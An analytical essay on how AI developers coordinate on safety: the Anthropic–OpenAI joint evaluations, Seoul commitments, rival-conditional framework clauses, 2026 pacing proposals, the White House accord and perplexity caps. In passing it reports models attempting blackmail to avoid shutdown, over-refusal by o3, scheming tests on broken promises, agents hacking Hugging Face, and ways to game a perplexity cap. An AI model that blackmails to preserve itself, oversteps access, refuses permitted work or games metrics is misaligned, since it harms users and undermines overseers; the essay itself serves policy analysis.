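OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent jailbreak failures and concluded that most of the gap between the two companies' models came from mistakes by their automatic grader. On the scheming tests, OpenAI found almost no difference between the models, even though it had developed nearly all the scenarios by testing them on its own smaller reasoning models. In one scenario, the model gets a powerful tool only after promising not to use it, then faces a situation in which it would benefit from breaking the promise.

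Anthropic focused on how models behave under pressure. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of its report, describes 50 automated investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 conversation turns. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with harmful requests, including drug synthesis and planning terrorist attacks. Every model sometimes tried blackmail to keep itself running when a scenario gave it the opportunity and a strong reason. The o3 model had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4% in extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

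Anthropic acknowledged that relying heavily on Claude to summarise and score the conversations may have introduced bias, and that the format of most of its tests may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from its own comparisons. A company could reasonably dispute a result it disliked, so tests like these couldn't yet establish whether a developer had broken a capability cap.

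The exercise also depended on each company's willingness to give the other access to its models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access shortly after the tests, saying that OpenAI had broken its ban on using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought that standard tools would make future rounds even easier.

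### Why shared evaluation is the easiest pact to keep

The two companies used their existing tests with few changes. Neither had to stop training a model or postpone a release, so taking part did not slow either company much. Each could also see immediately whether the other had done its share, because a missing report would have been obvious, whereas a breach of a joint pause may stay hidden for months.

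Repetition also helps. Suppose one round costs a developer an amount c in staff time, embarrassing findings and the risk of leaks, while the rival's findings are worth b to it. A developer that accepts the rival's findings and gives nothing back gets b once, but the rival then refuses to take part again. A developer that keeps the pact gets b − c in every round. If each round has a chance δ of leading to another, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so keeping the pact pays at least as well when

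(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

A 10% chance of another round is enough to sustain the pact if the cost is a tenth of the benefit, but the chance has to be 80% if the cost is four-fifths of the benefit. The prospect of another round is less likely to deter a developer from breaching a joint pause, because the cheater may win the race and no longer need its partner.

The calculation assumes that each side can tell when the other cheats. A developer that left out an awkward finding or ran an easy test would be much harder to catch than one that published nothing. Each side also gives up little only because the tests cover public models, which a rival can examine anyway. Tests of unreleased models would reveal more about future dangers, but they would also show a competitor what was coming. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge can lead a developer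 that is only slightly ahead to cut safety. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could run such tests without giving the results to a rival.

The pact is easy for its members to keep, and it restrains them very little. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic found, so the exercise may have helped confirm where OpenAI's models needed work. But the published results didn't oblige either company to withdraw a model or delay the next one.

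### Do such bodies stand in for binding rules?

On the day the Forum began, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum says it does no lobbying, but it has sent five public comments to US government bodies since September 2024, and these can shape rules. The wider worry is that a company can cite its membership as proof of responsibility, giving legislators less reason to act. The members also fund and govern the Forum, so they are unlikely to let it set a standard that would burden them heavily.

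In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the three companies were planning their own standards body and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Later reports added that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms, which can fine and expel firms and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Unlike FINRA, the planned body would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers were still unclear. Bill Gates said around the same time that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves.

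Defenders of voluntary bodies reply that such bodies can lead to binding rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Under the proposal, as summarised in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the body's voluntary reviews could eventually become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. A regulator would also need tests and thresholds, and the Forum's members have already developed some.

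The reply is fairly convincing about methods, since a government could adopt the jailbreak ratings or the biosafety threshold instead of starting from nothing. It is less convincing about the path to binding rules. According to Stan, the three companies wanted federal oversight at first, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. By that account, the voluntary body didn't displace a government rule, because the government had already declined to make one. But between July and September the proposal went from federal oversight to none, which moved it away from binding rules.

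## The 2024 Seoul commitments

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which, unlike Forum membership, oblige a company to stop development in extreme cases. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 at a summit on AI in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official publication, and AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, holds a full copy under the same title.

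Sixteen organisations signed at the start. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and Nvidia. The signatories include xAI and three Chinese developers, none of them Forum members, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not signed.

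### What each signatory promised

Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it handles severe risks from its most advanced models, before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each one also has to:

- assess the risks of such a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how it chose them
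- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights
- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold

A signatory promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risks below its thresholds. This goes further than the Forum's membership criterion, which concerned only deployment.

The commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach later if it publishes the change and its reasons. It may keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments cover only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the promise to stop may not apply to a signatory that falls well behind the leaders.

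### Thresholds, checks and penalties

Each signatory sets its own threshold, with input from its government "as appropriate", and the thresholds differ widely. The table uses evidence collected up to June 2026 for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks.

| Developer | Harm that its framework aims to prevent | Who decides whether to go ahead |
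| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Company leaders, who can reject their safety advisers' recommendation; a board committee can reverse them |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage | Not specified |
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion of damage | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |
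| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no figure | An "appropriate governance function", with no body named |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, with no figure | The Chief AI Officer |

OpenAI's definition starts at least ten times higher than xAI's in deaths and at least a hundred times higher in money. Anthropic's figures come from its legal compliance framework, and its main safety policy reserves "catastrophic" for more extreme harms, such as threats to human existence. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore follow their own rules and reach different conclusions about whether to stop, so these thresholds can't work as a capability cap. xAI also need not stop when a model crosses a threshold, because its framework allows that the benefits of release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

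The commitments do not assign anyone to verify compliance. Signatories only have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and check that they follow their safety frameworks. Anthropic has since promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. The Future of Life Institute found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

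The text contains no penalty, so a company that breaks its promise risks mainly bad publicity. At the earlier summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, four developers voluntarily agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given the British AI Safety Institute that access in late April 2024. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said at the time of the Seoul summit that the voluntary commitments needed to be backed by regulation.

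Some regulation has followed. California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and an Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit. These laws bind developers whether or not they signed anything in Seoul, but they build on documents that companies first wrote voluntarily. This supports the view that voluntary promises can prepare the way for binding ones.

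### A pact or parallel promises

The Seoul commitments look like a pact because rival companies accepted the same text and governments announced it on their behalf. Some companies probably signed partly because their competitors were signing. Signatories also agreed to work toward sharing information and to take emerging best practice into account, so one company's good methods can raise what people expect of the others.

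No signatory's duties depend on what another signatory does. If one company trained a model past its own threshold, the other nineteen would still have the same duties. They wouldn't have to pause in response, as they would under Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement. The signatories have therefore made parallel unilateral commitments, close to what Alaga and Schuett call voluntary pausing.

The commitments were easier to sign because no company had to accept inspection by a rival or negotiate a common limit. But they also lacked the threat that others will respond to a breach, which is the main thing that holds a pact together in the formal models. An unconditional promise to stop puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when a competitor ignores its own promise, so companies have a strong reason to later make their promises depend on what competitors do.

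### Who published a framework

The duty to publish is the easiest part of the commitments to check. METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed the following in December 2025.

| | Framework published | Something narrower published | No framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 16 signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
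| Four later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither document as a framework for severe risks. Eight of the 20 signatories still hadn't complied ten months after the February 2025 deadline, so at most 12 (60%) can have met it.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025. At least seven companies therefore did so either in the six weeks before the French summit or after it. xAI's current framework dates from August 2025, six months after the deadline, although METR lists it as an update of an earlier one.

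None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, but five of the eight signatories that failed to comply were from other countries. Evidence from the Future of Life Institute shows that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, two years after signing. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published frameworks, but they are among the richest and most closely watched signatories, so money and attention may explain this as much as the promise does.

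### What the graders found

A company can meet the duty to publish a framework and still commit itself to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many elements were missing or under-specified. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders, including rivals, to tell whether a company has kept them, so a rival couldn't use these documents to decide whether another company had defected.

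The Future of Life Institute's panel gave these grades for safety frameworks in July 2026:

| Developer | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published? | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (as Google) | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
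| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Companies that signed without publishing received no better grades than companies that never signed. One reviewer dismissed the bare signatures as "generic and used only as a reference". The grades show no sign that a signature alone changed a company's practice, though nine companies are too few to prove much and the grades average the opinions of reviewers who chose their own weights.

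The promise to stop is harder to assess than the duty to publish, because outsiders seldom know when a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, an unreleased system, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack abilities in its framework, and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Much of the work on Astra remained paused until it could meet a tougher security standard.

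This is evidence that a developer's own threshold can interrupt its work. The break-in may have been part of the reason, though OpenAI said the new measures were more than a reaction to it. OpenAI also announced a rewrite of the framework, now that its models were approaching the thresholds. It described the rewrite as tightening its standards, but under the Seoul text it could also loosen them if it published its reasons.

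### Clauses about a rival's conduct

Several developers have since written their competitors into their own promises. The clearest example is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote when it introduced the change, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed
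- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The rewrite announced in August may change the clause.

Anthropic's change was larger, because its earlier promise had no condition about rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces that commitment to pause to the first version of the policy. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced the commitment. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*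 (2026), which METR's *Published company policies* still listed as current in November, separates what the company will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A table in an appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of a company's AI researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. The third is not limited to these models.

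| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' safety, delaying as needed |
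| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic makes no firm promise about what it would do if a careless competitor were close behind. It would "strongly consider pausing" in that case too, but its leaders could also decide to go ahead because rivals already pose much of the risk. If that argument played a major role, the decision would need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic wrote that a situation in which some developers pause while less careful ones press ahead had "not yet arisen".

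The Future of Life Institute's panel says that Google DeepMind has also in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has weakened its own. These changes alone don't make either company's promise depend on its rivals, but Meta's framework has a less obvious link to them. One of its tests for the highest level of risk is whether releasing a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model can hardly do so if a competitor's released model already enables the same attack, so a rival's release could relax the test without any clause that mentions rivals.

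Such clauses may conflict with the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for a competitor's behaviour, so a company that used a rival's release to justify deploying a model above its own threshold would seem to break it. But the text lets companies define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", so a company could count the danger already present from rivals when it sets its threshold, and then never cross it.

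### A sensible condition or permission to defect

Anthropic's defence is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if the careful ones stop and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

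The race models partly support this. A company that stops alone can end up worst off, and a conditional promise it keeps may be worth more than an unconditional one it drops under pressure. A pact also makes each side's restraint depend on the other's. OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment would at least let outsiders know about it.

Critics see the same clauses as advance permission to defect. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. The institute's 2026 assessment warns of "a collective race to the bottom", and one of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

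This worry is reasonable, partly because the company that benefits from loosening its rules also decides whether a rival has triggered the condition. OpenAI's trigger is a public release, which outsiders can at least examine, and shared evaluation could help establish whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. But Anthropic's conditions depend partly on models that competitors will "soon" develop, which the company usually can't see. It admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation applies.

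A single careless company can also stop the promise to match competitors from applying. If Anthropic had five competitors with highly capable models, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to show that it had contained the risks, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five could. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud could count among the competitors even though they never signed the Seoul text.

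Finally, many small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the first careless release brings a 5% risk of disaster and each further one adds one percentage point. Each company that follows could truthfully call its own addition small, but after five of them the risk would have doubled to 10%. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but if every developer had the same clause, all of them could drop to just above the weakest. The least careful company would then set the level of safeguards, which is close to the outcome Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

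OpenAI's clause lets it do less when a rival does less, but doesn't require it to do more when a rival does more. Anthropic's second situation works the other way. If every competitor had strong safety measures, Anthropic would have to match them, delaying if necessary. If its competitors adopted the same wording, each company's duty would depend on the others' conduct, and their parallel promises would begin to work as a safety pact without a new agreement. But the companies would also comply with the clause if none of them had strong safety measures. Each could wait for evidence from the others before accepting any delay, which is the trust problem of the stag hunt.

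## The 2026 calls to slow down and the White House accord

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies publicly described this trust problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also write that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but make no requests of their own employers.

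*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of signatories on 28 July, and the list later grew to 1,171. Some signatories help decide what their companies train, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of science at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Developers in a stag hunt need something like this because each has to believe that the others are ready to cooperate. But signing required little sacrifice, so an executive who meant to keep racing could have signed too.

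### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called on the companies to slow down. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

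The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

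Anthropic committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. Only the second step would be a safety pact. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, apparently with antitrust law in mind. The third step is a matter for treaties. Amodei also made clear that pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, rather than that companies halt training.

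*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American lead over Chinese developers limits how long the second step could last without the third. If the lead is one year and the American companies halve their speed, then after two years they have made one year's progress, China has made two, and the lead is gone. If they stopped completely, the lead would be gone after one year. Either way, they gain only one year. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on safety, which would require a lead that long or China's cooperation.

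The replies came within hours. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. Eastern time. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. As Berkowitz quotes them, none of the posts included a limit, a date or a condition. Days later OpenAI confirmed that it had been in talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks, so the talks began before the essay appeared.

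### What six companies signed

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Super intelligence is Trump's new name for AI, and an executive order signed the same day tells federal agencies to use it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document has two pages, one of them for signatures. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

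- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls as well.
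- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

All six had already signed the Seoul commitments. The accord goes further than Seoul on checking, since it calls for an outside auditor, but it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. It also sets no limit on pace, gives nobody the power to enforce it, and contains no penalty. A company could train a far more capable model every month and still comply if its controls worked and its auditor and board committee were in place.

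Each auditor examines one company's controls and reports to that company's board. The accord gives the other signatories no right to see the reports, so a company could fall short without its rivals finding out. Even if they did find out, their own duties wouldn't change. As in Seoul, the companies have made parallel unilateral commitments. The regular meetings come closest to a pact, since the companies could negotiate common limits there.

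Fewer companies signed than in Seoul. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Nvidia signed, but it mainly sells chips to the other signatories.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord "a start". Basu's summary of the terms is that companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

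On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer alone wouldn't solve that problem, because executives can ignore an internal team's warnings. The fourth layer might, if the team can reach board members who are willing to overrule the chief executive.

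### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

The outside auditor in the accord has much the same job as the embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step. Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access on 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and to know how evaluations can go wrong.

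Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already explained why embedded evaluators might not work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply to join the company. Anthropic's ban on evaluators holding equity addresses a direct conflict of interest, but it doesn't stop them from wanting a job there later. Karpf also cites a critic of METR who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

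The first results partly answer these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

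Such an arrangement could help to verify a safety pact, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, without passing a company's secrets to a rival. But the rival would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and the evidence isn't always clear. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

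METR had also published an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in August. If several companies gave METR the same access under similar contracts, it would be close to the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. That auditor can also require a pause, whereas METR can report what it finds at Anthropic but can't order the company to stop.

### The proposals of November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation. The essay came out on 30 November and outlines five principles:

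1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. embedded evaluators
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without enough human control
5. pacing the frontier of AI

One of the limits is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei would also give the government power to block risky training. He still opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

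If a company needs six months of work with one model to build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to about eight or nine months and cut the company's pace by a quarter to a third. That is the most the wait could achieve, and the real effect would probably be smaller, because the company could keep using its older models in the meantime. Rivals can't see when a company starts using a model internally, so the rule would also depend on the evaluators inside the company.

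If the five principles became law, they would apply to every frontier developer in the country, and none would have to trust the others. Congress hasn't passed anything like them. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may push a bill through, though the White House might resist it.

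OpenAI's proposal is closer to a pact. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, but admitted that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Altman hoped the developers would agree on common limits, and linked the idea to the standards companies had promised to work on under the White House accord.

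Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay, after it appeared. Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the limits would move. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up. Downes (2026), in a brief commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a conditional limit still restrains a company if the condition is hard to meet. But OpenAI has not yet set the limits or the safeguards.

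### Why perplexity makes a poor cap

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions give a lower perplexity. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

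A limit on perplexity would set a floor that no developer's model may go below. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, quote Pachocki's phrase "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and offered to collaborate, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

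The first is that loss gives no information about reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures for several OpenAI models, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
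| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. OpenAI's own chart suggests that loss and capability can diverge even further. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If so, a cap set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed almost everything OpenAI released until late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. The cap would restrict more today, because pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

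Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year under a cap would still bring about six months' normal progress. Ivanov is far from certain that the result applies to the leading companies' models. The result also comes from a period without a cap. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so progress under a real cap could be faster than 52% of the normal rate.

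The second drawback Kaplan names is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would give almost no probability to any word containing that letter, so it would score terribly on ordinary text and pass under the cap. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a written argument that a system is safe, because it is a concrete number.

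Two honest developers can also report different perplexities for models that predict text equally well. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first needs 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2⁴ = 16, while the second needs 5 bits and has a perplexity of 32. A rule against models with a perplexity below 20 would stop the first and allow the second. Even one company can change how it splits text, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Measuring bits per character instead of per token would remove the effect of tokenization, but the developers would still have to agree on a test passage that none of them had used in training.

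The third drawback is that a cap could make AI development more dangerous. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also says that companies could use the wait to find better training methods, and might then advance very quickly once the cap rose.

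Pachocki's article itself names four problems that Larsen and colleagues list, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the fact that perplexity ignores progress outside pretraining. Another is that perplexity has no clear connection to dangerous abilities, so a regulator couldn't use it to tell whether a model can break into a bank. Pachocki's limits would also include "other measurements", so Kaplan's first objection applies mainly to a cap based on perplexity alone.

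Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more relevant to the danger, but they are harder to reduce to a number that rivals would accept. When METR assessed the speedup in AI research with employee-like access to Anthropic, both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple freeze on perplexity for a few months would be good but worse than other ways of pacing, and that it could be part of a better system.

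### Has anyone slowed because the others did?

The table separates what the companies have done or undertaken themselves from what they want everyone to do.

| Company | Its own actions and promises | What it has urged on all developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The accord, embedded evaluators, and first voluntary steps towards its five principles | Limits on the rate of progress, and a law that includes a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |
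| OpenAI | The accord, two temporary pauses, and publication of its perplexity figures | Common limits that developers may cross only with adequate safeguards |
| Google and xAI | The accord | Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down |
| Meta and Nvidia | The accord | No limit proposed alongside the accord |

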